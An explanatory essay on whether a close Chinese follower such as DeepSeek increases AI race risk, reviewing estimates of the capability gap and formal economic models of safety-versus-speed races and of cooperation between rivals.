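# Does a Strong Second AI Developer Such as DeepSeek Reduce or Increase Race Risk?

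## What is a strong second developer, and how close is it now?

In the debate about competition in artificial intelligence (AI), a strong second developer is a company outside the United States that stays close behind the leading American laboratories without passing them. Since January 2025 the usual example has been DeepSeek, a Chinese company. The American leaders are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose best models form the frontier, meaning the most capable AI at a given time. Researchers and officials disagree about whether a close follower reduces or increases race risk, the added chance of catastrophe that comes from competing to be first.

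### DeepSeek and the release of R1

Liang Wenfeng, who also ran the hedge fund High-Flyer, founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023. On 20 January 2025 the company released R1, a reasoning model. Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. R1 had open weights, so anyone could download its trained parameters, run them and alter them. In the same weeks, three other Chinese laboratories announced models that they claimed could match o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, according to *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS.

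DeepSeek's R1 performed almost as well as OpenAI's o1 and looked cheap to build. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, R1 scored 1,400 in February 2025 on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, and o1 scored 1,405. DeepSeek put the training cost of V3, the model on which it built R1, at $5.6 million. *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, from the London defence institute RUSI, compares this with an estimated $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but adds that DeepSeek's full costs, including hardware, staff and experiments, were much higher.

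Investors had assumed that competitive models would need ever more computing power. On 27 January, shares in Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, fell 17 percent, and American technology stocks lost about $1 trillion in value. The stocks recovered part of the loss within the week.

Many people in Washington spoke of a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. The argument soon turned to export controls, the American limits on selling advanced chips to China. *DeepSeek* (Froman, 2025) collects the views of fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations. One of them, Rush Doshi, described two camps. "Downplayers" held that DeepSeek had a hidden supply of advanced chips and that the controls therefore still mattered. "Hypers" held that the company had got around the controls, through innovation or purchases, and that the controls were therefore a mistake.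 DeepSeek's founder said access to chips was the company's biggest difficulty.

CSIS and RUSI rejected the comparison with Sputnik, mainly because Chinese models still depended on American hardware. RUSI thought China was unlikely to overtake the United States in the medium term. Chinese developers have since stayed close but have not taken the lead, which fits that forecast.

### How large the gap is

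How close Chinese models are to American ones depends on the measure. In March 2026 the best American model on Arena, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 1,503, and the best Chinese one, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464. Stanford HAI gives this as an American lead of 2.7 percent, but the percentage is hard to interpret because Arena scores, like chess ratings, have no natural zero. Only the difference between scores is meaningful. By the usual chess formula, a 39-point difference means that voters would prefer the American model in about 56 of 100 comparisons. That margin is small, though it reflects what voters happen to ask and like. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that a high place on Arena may come partly from tuning a model to the site.

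*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in time. It takes an open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level 93 days earlier. The lag had been only 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights. It grows by a day every day until a new Chinese model shortens it, so an estimate depends partly on when it is made. By the same method, R1 was 130 days behind at its release, though Arena voters placed it level with the best American model at almost the same time.

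Followers are further behind in cybersecurity than in general ability. In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI on 16 October 2026 put the leading open-weight model in cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. In July, the British government's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on short tasks and a model almost seven months older in simulated attacks on whole networks. For most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

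Models that are only months apart can still differ greatly in what they can do. The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test used 41 real flaws in the engine that runs code inside the Chrome browser and scored how far each model got towards a working attack. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 averaged 32.2 percent and the leading American models 76.2 percent. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none.

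For DeepSeek itself the main official evaluation is American. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and put it about eight months behind the frontier. The method comes from school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which tasks the models solved, then compares the abilities of Chinese and American models by release date. V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the test, scored 460 points higher than V4 Pro on CAISI's scale. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were roughly twelve times V4 Pro's.

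DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro nearly equalled GPT-5.5 in mathematics, scoring 96 percent against 99 on one competition, but it scored 44 percent against 78 on a programming test that CAISI keeps private. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tailor a model to a public test, and its questions can leak into the training data, so a private test is a better guide to how a model will handle unfamiliar work.

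The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* questions CAISI's figure. It suggests that the agency has a political agenda and notes that an independent index shows a steady gap where CAISI shows a widening one. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which makes deliberate selection less likely. But the number of months it estimates depends on giving its five fields equal weight, and V4 Pro was weak in two of them, cybersecurity and abstract reasoning.

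The estimates also compare different models. Arena's figure covers the best Chinese model of any kind, while Raschka and Epoch AI count only those with open weights. Epoch AI's cybersecurity figure dates from a week before Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. None of the estimates includes models that a laboratory has built but not released. If American companies wait longer than Chinese companies to release finished models, the true gap is wider than these estimates.

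A month also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put that model four to six months behind the frontier in July 2026, a shorter lag than before, but added that "the months are denser now". When the frontier moves faster, a follower can stay the same number of months behind and still fall further behind in ability.

A fair estimate of the lag in late 2026 is three to four months for general ability on public tests. A lag of at least six months is more likely for cyberattack skills and for problems that developers have not seen in advance.

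### A position that several firms have held

By late 2026 the best open-weight model came from Moonshot, not DeepSeek. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It overtook models from Xiaomi and DeepSeek, among others (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Earlier in the year Z.ai had the highest-scoring open-weight model on Arena, and in the spring CAISI called DeepSeek's V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested.

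DeepSeek's latest model competes on price. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash with open weights in September 2026 and charges $0.60 per million output tokens (word fragments) off-peak, according to Franzen (2026), *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*. Moonshot charges $10 for the same amount from Kimi K3.1 Pro. In October, DeepSeek released an upgrade, V4.1-Flash-1017, which The Information's *DeepSeek’s Upgraded V4.1-Flash Model Shakes Up AI Industry* describes as closer to the frontier than its predecessor. By mid-November, V4.1-Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many models, according to OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*.

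In this debate, "DeepSeek" therefore refers more to the position of close second developer than to one company. If DeepSeek closed tomorrow, most of the arguments would apply unchanged to Moonshot, Z.ai or Alibaba.

### The four parts of race risk

Competition to be first could lead to catastrophe through accidents, loss of control, misuse or war, and a close follower may affect each of these risks differently.

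Accidents happen when developers skimp on safety work. A developer that fears falling a month behind a rival may cut a month of testing and release a model with a fault that the tests would have found. If hospitals, banks or power grids run on that model, the harm can be great even though people can still switch it off.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against people's wishes and nobody can correct or stop it. Haste increases this danger because a developer in a hurry may build a very capable system while the methods for controlling such systems are not yet ready.

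A model can be misused even when it works as intended. Someone could use a capable system to attack computer networks or help make a biological weapon, and the danger depends on how many people can access such a system and what safeguards it has. The followers are further behind in safeguards than in capability. The safety nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a series of tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with possible weapons uses, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. UK AISI points out that a developer cannot recall a model once its weights are public.

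War is the remaining danger. A government that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage from AI might use force to prevent it, or might misread the rival's intentions in a crisis.

A single change can reduce some of these dangers without affecting others. For example, if the US and China agreed to slow the training of new models, developers would have more time for safety work, making accidents and loss of control less likely. But the agreement would not reduce misuse of models whose weights are already public.

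### Gap, number and hostility

People who argue about DeepSeek often confuse how large the gap between developers is, how many developers there are and how hostile they are to each other, because R1's release seemed to change all three at once.

The gap is how far the follower is behind the leader, usually measured in months. It limits how long the leader could pause and still be first, which is why Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, ties any American slowdown to the size of the lead over China. The number of developers can change without changing this gap. When Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026, the field gained another American competitor about six months behind the frontier, but the gap between the leading American and Chinese models did not change.

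In the Arena scores of March 2026, four American developers (Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI) were within 22 points of one another, a smaller gap than the one between the best American and best Chinese models. Without any Chinese developers, the leader would still have had a close American rival, but no competitor under a government that Washington regards as an adversary.

Hostility, called enmity in formal models of AI races, is how much worse a developer finds a rival's victory than its own. It need not rise or fall with the capability gap. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones, while talk of China "catching up" or winning has continued. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would let the United States slow down, nobody had a clear answer. If fear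 of the rival drives policy more than the measured gap does, a wider gap alone may not make anyone more cautious.

A close second developer could lower race risk by making a lead less valuable. If any lead will last only a few months, developers gain little by rushing for one, and both sides are better off sharing safety research and agreeing on rules. A follower strong enough to retaliate could also give the leader a reason to keep its agreements.

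The opposing case is that a close second makes every developer hurry, hardens the rivalry between the United States and China, and raises the danger of conflict. With a rival a few months behind, any delay for safety looks like a risk of losing. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, concluded from Kimi K3 in July 2026 that the United States must not let excessive regulation slow it down.

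## Why might a close rival make developers take more risk?

David Sacks's warning against regulation that slows American developers assumes that safety work slows development. A developer that uses time, staff and computing power for testing has less of them for building its next AI system. Economists and political scientists have studied this trade-off with formal models since 2013. In most of these models, developers with a rival take more risk than a single developer would, even when every developer fears a catastrophe. The models differ on how much the gap between rivals matters and on whether a third or fourth rival adds to the danger.

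### What a lead buys

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work starts from. Several teams compete to create the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which represents its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first. Its AI works as planned with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

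A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, give the example of a team with an e of 0.4, which regards a rival's victory as 40 percent as bad as a disaster. When e is 1, the team regards the two as equally bad.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. This lead is measured on the same scale as safety, so a leader with Δ = 0.6 can take 60 percent of full precautions and still tie with a follower that takes none.

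The follower's willingness to gamble limits how careful the leader can be. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only with a safety level just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about s − Δ. If it accepts second place, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s, because the leader's AI works with probability s and the follower values that result at 1 − e. The follower has no reason to gamble as long as s − Δ is no greater than (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore raise its safety until the two are equal, at

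s = Δ / e

or to complete safety if Δ is larger than e. This is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone.

If two teams have an enmity of 0.8 and the leader is ahead by 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the risk of disaster is 25 percent. If the lead is only 0.1, the leader chooses 0.125, and the risk is 87.5 percent. Halving the enmity to 0.4 would remove the risk when the lead is large, but would lower it only to 75 percent when the lead is small. There is no known way to convert months into this scale, so we can't use the formula to work out how dangerous a lead of three or four months is.

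Enmity depends partly on what the loser misses out on, so sharing the winnings lowers it. Bova and colleagues add a "windfall clause" to the model, in which every developer promises to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. If developers pledge half and regard a donation as 40 percent as bad as a disaster, Bova and colleagues' formula reduces enmity of 0.8 to an effective 0.5. The leader with the small lead then raises its safety from 0.125 to 0.2.

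Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, so only the nearest rival affects the leader. On that assumption, a Chinese follower adds no pressure when an American rival is closer, as several were in the Arena scores of March 2026. If enmity differs between rivals, the leader's safety level is limited to the lowest value of Δ / e among its followers, so a foreign rival with much higher enmity can matter more than a closer domestic one. For example, an American rival 0.1 behind with enmity of 0.2 would allow a safety level of 0.5, while a Chinese rival 0.3 behind with enmity of 0.9 would allow only 0.33.

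### What developers know about each other

In the example above, both teams knew exactly how far apart they were. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that such knowledge usually raises the risk. Suppose two teams have enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose complete safety. The average risk of disaster is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if each knows both capabilities.

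This ranking depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, drop that assumption. In their model two states compete, and each state's performance k is its capability minus its safety. The probability that state *i* beats state *j* is

p = e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ))

The number m measures the race's decisiveness, or how reliably a small advantage wins it. A state with a performance lead of 0.5 wins 62 percent of the time at m = 1, with much of the rest due to luck, and 95 percent at m = 6. As m grows without limit, the model becomes Armstrong's.

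Learning a rival's capability now has two opposite effects. States that discover a wide gap feel less pressure to cut safety, because the follower is unlikely to overtake the leader. States that discover a narrow gap cut safety sharply, because even a small cut could decide the race. The first effect is stronger when decisiveness is low or moderate, so states that know each other's capabilities are safer than states that know only their own. The second effect is stronger when decisiveness is high. In a simulation with enmity of 0.9, it became the stronger effect when decisiveness (m) reached 6.

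How decisive a small lead is matters so much here because a small cut in safety changes the odds of winning most for states that know they are level. If small leads rarely decide the race, cutting safety no longer brings that gain, and both states quickly become more careful. States that can't see each other's position change their behaviour less when small leads become less decisive.

Races are also generally more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that small advantages settle the outcome. A state that cuts safety accepts extra risk for a better chance of winning, and in a more decisive race the same cut improves that chance more. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that if states know only their own capability, or not even that, risk never falls as decisiveness rises. When capabilities are public, risk rises steeply with decisiveness in their simulations but falls slightly when decisiveness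 is very high.

They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could know whether extra effort would succeed. American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments believed a bomb was achievable and could forecast roughly when. The United States greatly increased its spending and later conducted the first test, even though some of its physicists still worried the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

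Two other cases concern what a country knows about its rival. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. When the mistake was discovered in 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate public information might have prevented that rush. Information had the opposite effect when the launch of Sputnik showed the United States that it was narrowly behind. Washington sped up a satellite programme that it had given low priority, and the first American satellite flew four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are weak evidence for it.

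Much of what developers know about DeepSeek and Moonshot is public, because both release open weights and CAISI publishes estimates of how far behind they are. Whether this information calms the race depends on how lasting an advantage developers think winning would bring. If AI soon speeds up its own development, a lead of a few months could become permanent, and news of a close follower would make everyone hurry. If followers can copy each advance within months, such a lead matters less, and accurate measurements are more likely to calm the race.

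In the basic version of the model, only the winner's precautions count. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count too, both states chose less safety, because each received only part of the benefit of its own care. This version fits AI better, since Chinese followers release their AI models whether or not they are first.

The other extension lets states differ in how much they fear a disaster. If one state fears it less and cuts corners, its rival cuts corners too. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect autocracies to fear disaster less, by analogy with war, where democracies take more care to avoid casualties. They offer no evidence from AI for this.

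### A follower that cannot quite catch up

In Armstrong's model, a close follower becomes more dangerous if it catches up with the leader. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe reach a different result for some followers in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which examines when a state will use a powerful technology before it has learned how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is weak, the follower waits unless it catches up. If the rivals are very hostile and the follower is fairly strong, the follower uses the technology early, because a gamble is its best chance of winning. In that case, the shared risk falls if the follower catches up.

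On this view, a rival that always stays close behind could be more dangerous than an equal one, but only when hostility is high. In that case, export controls that keep a capable follower slightly behind the leader could make it more reckless. If the controls left the follower too far behind to compete, it would have little reason to take extra risks.

### Does each additional developer make the race worse?

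Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams usually mean more danger. When capabilities are public, this happens because a larger field is more likely to include a team close to the leader. The average lead is a third of the range of capabilities with two teams and a sixth with five. For capabilities between 0 and 1 and enmity of 1, their formula gives an average risk of 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. At enmity of 0.5, the risks are 42 and 67 percent.

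An extra team can also lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more to winning than cutting corners does. Strong teams then expect to win and take full precautions, while weak teams cut corners. With more teams in the race, a weak one is less likely to win. For enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 5, the risk falls from 3.0 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. This exception is narrow because it applies only to races that are already fairly safe and requires teams to keep their capabilities secret, which open-weight developers no longer do.

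*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) describes a broader exception. In its model, each developer chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but a catastrophe follows if any developer passes a threshold that nobody knows in advance. The risk to everyone therefore depends on the developer with the loosest restrictions. A more cautious developer lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium all developers choose the same level. Which levels are possible in equilibrium depends only on the preferences of the most reckless developer, the one that values winning most.

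In this model, adding a second developer creates the danger, and further developers tend to reduce it. When many compete, loosening safety slightly is less likely to change who wins. The factor (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of developers, measures this effect and falls from 0.25 with two developers to 0.16 with five. By Polborn's inequality, however, a third developer lowers the pressure only if the most reckless one values victory less than it fears catastrophe. A newcomer more reckless than all the others can also raise the danger, however many others there are.

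DeepSeek's predicted effect on risk depends on who counts as a player. If the contest is between two governments, a strong Chinese follower raises the number of players from one to two, which is the worst case. If each company is a player, DeepSeek joins at least four American competitors, and in Polborn's model its entry might even reduce the pressure to take risks.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a later paper that Polborn co-wrote, points in the opposite direction. It models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm spends a larger share on speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end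 in catastrophe.

Firms also expect to gain from AGI only if there are fewer of them than a critical number. Above that number, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains why in UChicago Harris (2026), an article from the authors' school of public policy. A catastrophe caused by a rival would harm a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so the firm may as well stay and try to win. This would explain why heads of AI companies warn of disaster but still build quickly.

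DeepSeek fits the model only in part, because it brought its own money, staff and chips rather than taking a share of a fixed American pool. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on the chance of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because they support safety work as well as speed. In that case, limiting a follower's chips could leave it with fewer resources for safety.

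### How much faster do more laboratories race?

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show the direction of fragmentation's effect. Gan (2026) quantifies a similar effect in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to use for making models more capable. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them have at stake.

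The central quantity is the hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe may happen, per month, given that it has not happened yet. Delay gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, but it also means living longer with dangerous systems. Gan adds up the hazard over the whole period and calls the net reduction from one more month of delay V, the value of a month. A laboratory stops speeding up where

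V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

- N is the number of laboratories.
- r is the monthly discount rate, the amount by which a payoff loses value if it comes a month later.
- κ (kappa) measures how much an early arrival helps. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by e^κ.
- π is the commercial prize for leadership as a share of everything the laboratories have at stake, which includes their value as businesses without the prize.

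A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if that month removes at least as much hazard as the right-hand side. Gan's main case illustrates where this threshold comes from. It has three laboratories, with r at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half.

If one laboratory arrives a month earlier than the others, its chance of winning the prize rises from 33.3 percent to about 35. With a prize of this size, that raises its expected payoff by 2.5 percent. It gains another 0.25 percent because the payoff comes sooner, for a total gain of 2.75 percent. The laboratory weighs this gain against the added danger. Because it runs only one of three development efforts, its haste adds only V/3 to the total hazard. It stops speeding up when V/3 equals 2.75 percent, which puts V at about 8.3 percent a month. The formula gives the same total: 0.25 for discounting, 0.50 because each laboratory counts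 only a third of the hazard, and 7.5 for the contest over the prize.

If a common rule sets the same research share for all laboratories, they arrive together, and one of them wins the prize whatever the pace. Discounting is then the only reason to hurry, so the hurdle falls to 0.25 percent, a thirty-third of its level when they race.

The hurdle rises with each added laboratory, from 5.0 percent with two to 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four, because every laboratory then takes into account a smaller share of the hazard and has one more rival to take the prize from. Gan's calibration gives the following outcomes for these hurdles.

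| Laboratories | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real danger. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose κ so that three racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on research. The row for three laboratories therefore repeats the assumptions, and the other rows follow from the model. The common rule in the table is close to a complete halt. If that rule could delay the end of the period by at most 12 months, the risk would be 47 percent.

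Gan also tries a much lower danger level, 25 percent at full speed. The common rule then reduces the risk to 3.8 percent, and the hurdle for a racing laboratory is 1.7 percent a month, about seven times the hurdle under the rule. Racing laboratories still move faster than they would jointly choose to, but the loss from racing is much smaller. How worrying an extra competitor is therefore depends heavily on how dangerous advanced AI is.

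The main version of the model assumes that total hazard at a given pace stays the same however many laboratories there are. If each new laboratory instead adds its own full hazard, laboratories may slow down when the field grows beyond three. Total risk still rose in the cases Gan calculated, from one laboratory to five, because there were more places where something could go wrong. This second version probably describes DeepSeek better, because DeepSeek trains its own models.

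More safety work does not remove the pressure either. When Gan raised every laboratory's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the risk fell from 75 to 54 percent, but the laboratories raced harder. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the risk was 4 percent. A single laboratory also achieves little by slowing down alone. If one of the three slowed to the pace of the common rule, the others would cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk would still be 57 percent.

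Each laboratory in this model chooses one research share and keeps it, so the laboratories cannot reward or punish each other over time. In other models, such as Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), rivals use those rewards and punishments to hold each other to a slower pace. The laboratories in this model also keep their discoveries private. Gan calculates that if they all published every finding immediately, the race would slow to the pace of the common rule.

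### From equal laboratories to a Chinese follower

In Gan's model, the laboratories are equal and all in one country. A Chinese developer starts months behind, has fewer advanced chips and answers to another government, so adding DeepSeek is not equivalent to moving from three laboratories to four in the table.

By a rough calculation using Gan's contest formula with κ at 0.075, a leader six months ahead of a single follower would have a 61 percent chance of winning the prize. Another month of lead would add 1.8 percentage points, compared with 1.9 if the two were level. By this measure, a follower six months behind gives the leader nearly as much reason to hurry as an equal would.

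Armstrong's model produces a very different result, because a lead of the right size makes the leader completely safe. The two models differ in how decisive a lead is. If the highest score always wins, as in Armstrong's model, a narrow gap is much more dangerous than a wide one. If a lead only improves the odds, as in Gan's model, having a serious rival at all matters more than whether it is three or eight months behind. A wider American lead would then do little to reduce the leader's risk-taking.

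The equal-laboratory model also leaves out copying. In a companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan models a foreign follower that is six months behind and advances through its own research and by absorbing the leader's discoveries, which initially account for 81 percent of its progress. If the leader stopped, the follower would lose most of this help as it caught up and would need 12 months to close the six-month gap.

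The six- and 12-month figures are again inputs from the AI Futures Project, and the 81 percent follows from them. If followers depend this much on the leader, the case for hurrying is weaker than it looks, because some of the leader's speed is passed on to its rival and a pause shortens the lead by less than the length of the pause.

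## Can a close race make both sides willing to slow down?

In the race models of Armstrong and Gan, a rival gives a developer a reason to take more risk. Some writers argue instead that a close race should make both sides want to call it off, because each has a serious chance of losing. Goldstein and Salib (2025) made this argument in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, six weeks after DeepSeek released R1.

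### A race that both runners would rather cancel

Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, compare the contest between the United States and China to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish while the opponent starts ten miles away can reasonably run. Two runners who start at the same point would do better to cancel the race and keep what they have.

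Goldstein and Salib want to cancel the race without halting AI. Both countries would develop it together and obtain the most powerful systems at about the same time, so that neither could dominate the other. Both would still gain the economic growth and the new medicines. This would remove much of the fear of losing, but development would slow only if the partners chose to slow it.

The argument depends on risk aversion, the preference for a safe middling result over a gamble. If each government values winning at 1, losing at 0 and the present balance of power at 0.6, it would rather cancel the race when its chance of winning is below 60 percent. A side with a 90 percent chance would therefore refuse, but both would agree if each had a 50 percent chance. If both valued the present balance at less than 0.5, at least one would prefer to race whatever the odds.

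Goldstein and Salib also consider races with "momentum", in which each extra step of lead is worth more than the last. In their example, a country whose AI is 5 percent better than its rival's gains about 5 percent of world output, and one whose AI is 10 percent better gains 20 percent. If the gain grows with the square of the lead, which fits both figures, the first percentage point of lead is worth 0.2 percent of output and the tenth is worth 3.8 percent. A country that is ahead therefore has good reason to keep racing, while two evenly matched countries gain little from their next step, and each can cancel the other's step by matching it.

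This reply is weaker than the footrace because it counts only the immediate gain from each step and ignores how early steps make later ones easier. If better AI speeds up AI research, the first percentage point is valuable because it leads to the tenth. The reply also conflicts with the contest formulas of Emery-Xu and Gan, in which a small improvement counts most when the rivals are level. Goldstein and Salib's curve fits a world where slightly better AI brings slightly more power, while the contest formulas fit one where the first to cross some threshold takes the prize.

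### Promises that nobody can check

Both governments may want to cancel the race and still end up racing. Suppose the present balance is still worth 0.6 and an even race 0.5, and a country that races in secret after its rival has stopped has a 90 percent chance of winning. If the rival keeps the agreement, breaking it is worth 0.9 and keeping it 0.6. If the rival cheats, racing is worth 0.5 and keeping the agreement 0.1. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

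Quick detection changes this, because if the rival notices within weeks and resumes racing, the cheater's chance of winning might be only 55 percent, which is worth less than the agreement. Goldstein and Salib accept that each side would worry about the other racing in secret. But they point to New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces, and argue that the industrial capacity needed for the very best AI is hard to hide. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), they concede that a simple promise to share models would not be credible, because a country could build a better model in secret and hand over a worse one. They therefore propose a jointly run laboratory.

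A close race makes an agreement to slow down more attractive, but it also increases the reward for cheating. When two rivals are about even, a few months of secret work could put one clearly ahead, while a country that was years behind would gain little from the same few months.

The argument also weakens if one side expects to pull ahead. A government cares about its chance of winning in the end, and the present gap is only one guide to that. A government whose models are level with its rival's may still put its chance at 70 percent because it has more chips, and so refuse to cancel the race. Both governments can even be confident at once, since their estimates need not add up to 100 percent.

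Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that the race is a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Racing raises the risks of war between great powers and of losing control of AI, so a state does best to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same. If any race in the example above carries a 40 percent chance of a disaster as bad as losing, secret racing is worth 0.54, less than the 0.6 from keeping the agreement. Racing is still the better response to a rival that races, so each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

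### Pacing under a shared danger

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, examines when two rivals would hold back without a treaty or regulator. In the model, two firms each choose a speed of development, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, and the capability frontier, A, is the leading firm's capability.

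A safety threshold, X, represents the state of safety research and institutions' readiness. It rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, so safety advances more slowly than a racing firm. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face the same hazard, which depends on the distance A − X and never falls as that distance grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. During a pause, models already above the threshold stay dangerous until safety catches up.

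Until a disaster happens, firm *i* with rival *j* earns profit at the rate

e^(α·Aᵢ − β·Aⱼ)

Here Aᵢ and Aⱼ are the two firms' capabilities, α measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β measures how much its rival's progress lowers it. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh measure the danger of racing by its "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety threshold as harmful as it actually is. They compare this with what a firm gives up by slowing to the speed of safety. Each firm loses profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β) if both slow down. A firm that slows down alone loses more, (1 − g)α, because it also falls behind its rival. These two losses divide the possible values of the effective hazard into three regions. The numbers below use α = 2, β = 1 and safety at half of racing speed.

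| Effective hazard | Possible equilibria | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only racing | Faster growth is worth the danger, even compared with joint pacing |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing | Pacing is better for both, but slowing down alone does not pay |
| Above 1 | Only pacing | The danger is so great that slowing down pays even if the rival races |

Strong rivalry can make pacing easier in this model. As β approaches α, firms gain almost nothing from advancing together, and the lower limit falls towards zero, so even a small shared danger is enough to make pacing possible. This supports the footrace argument, since two rivals that only cancel out each other's gains have little reason to race.

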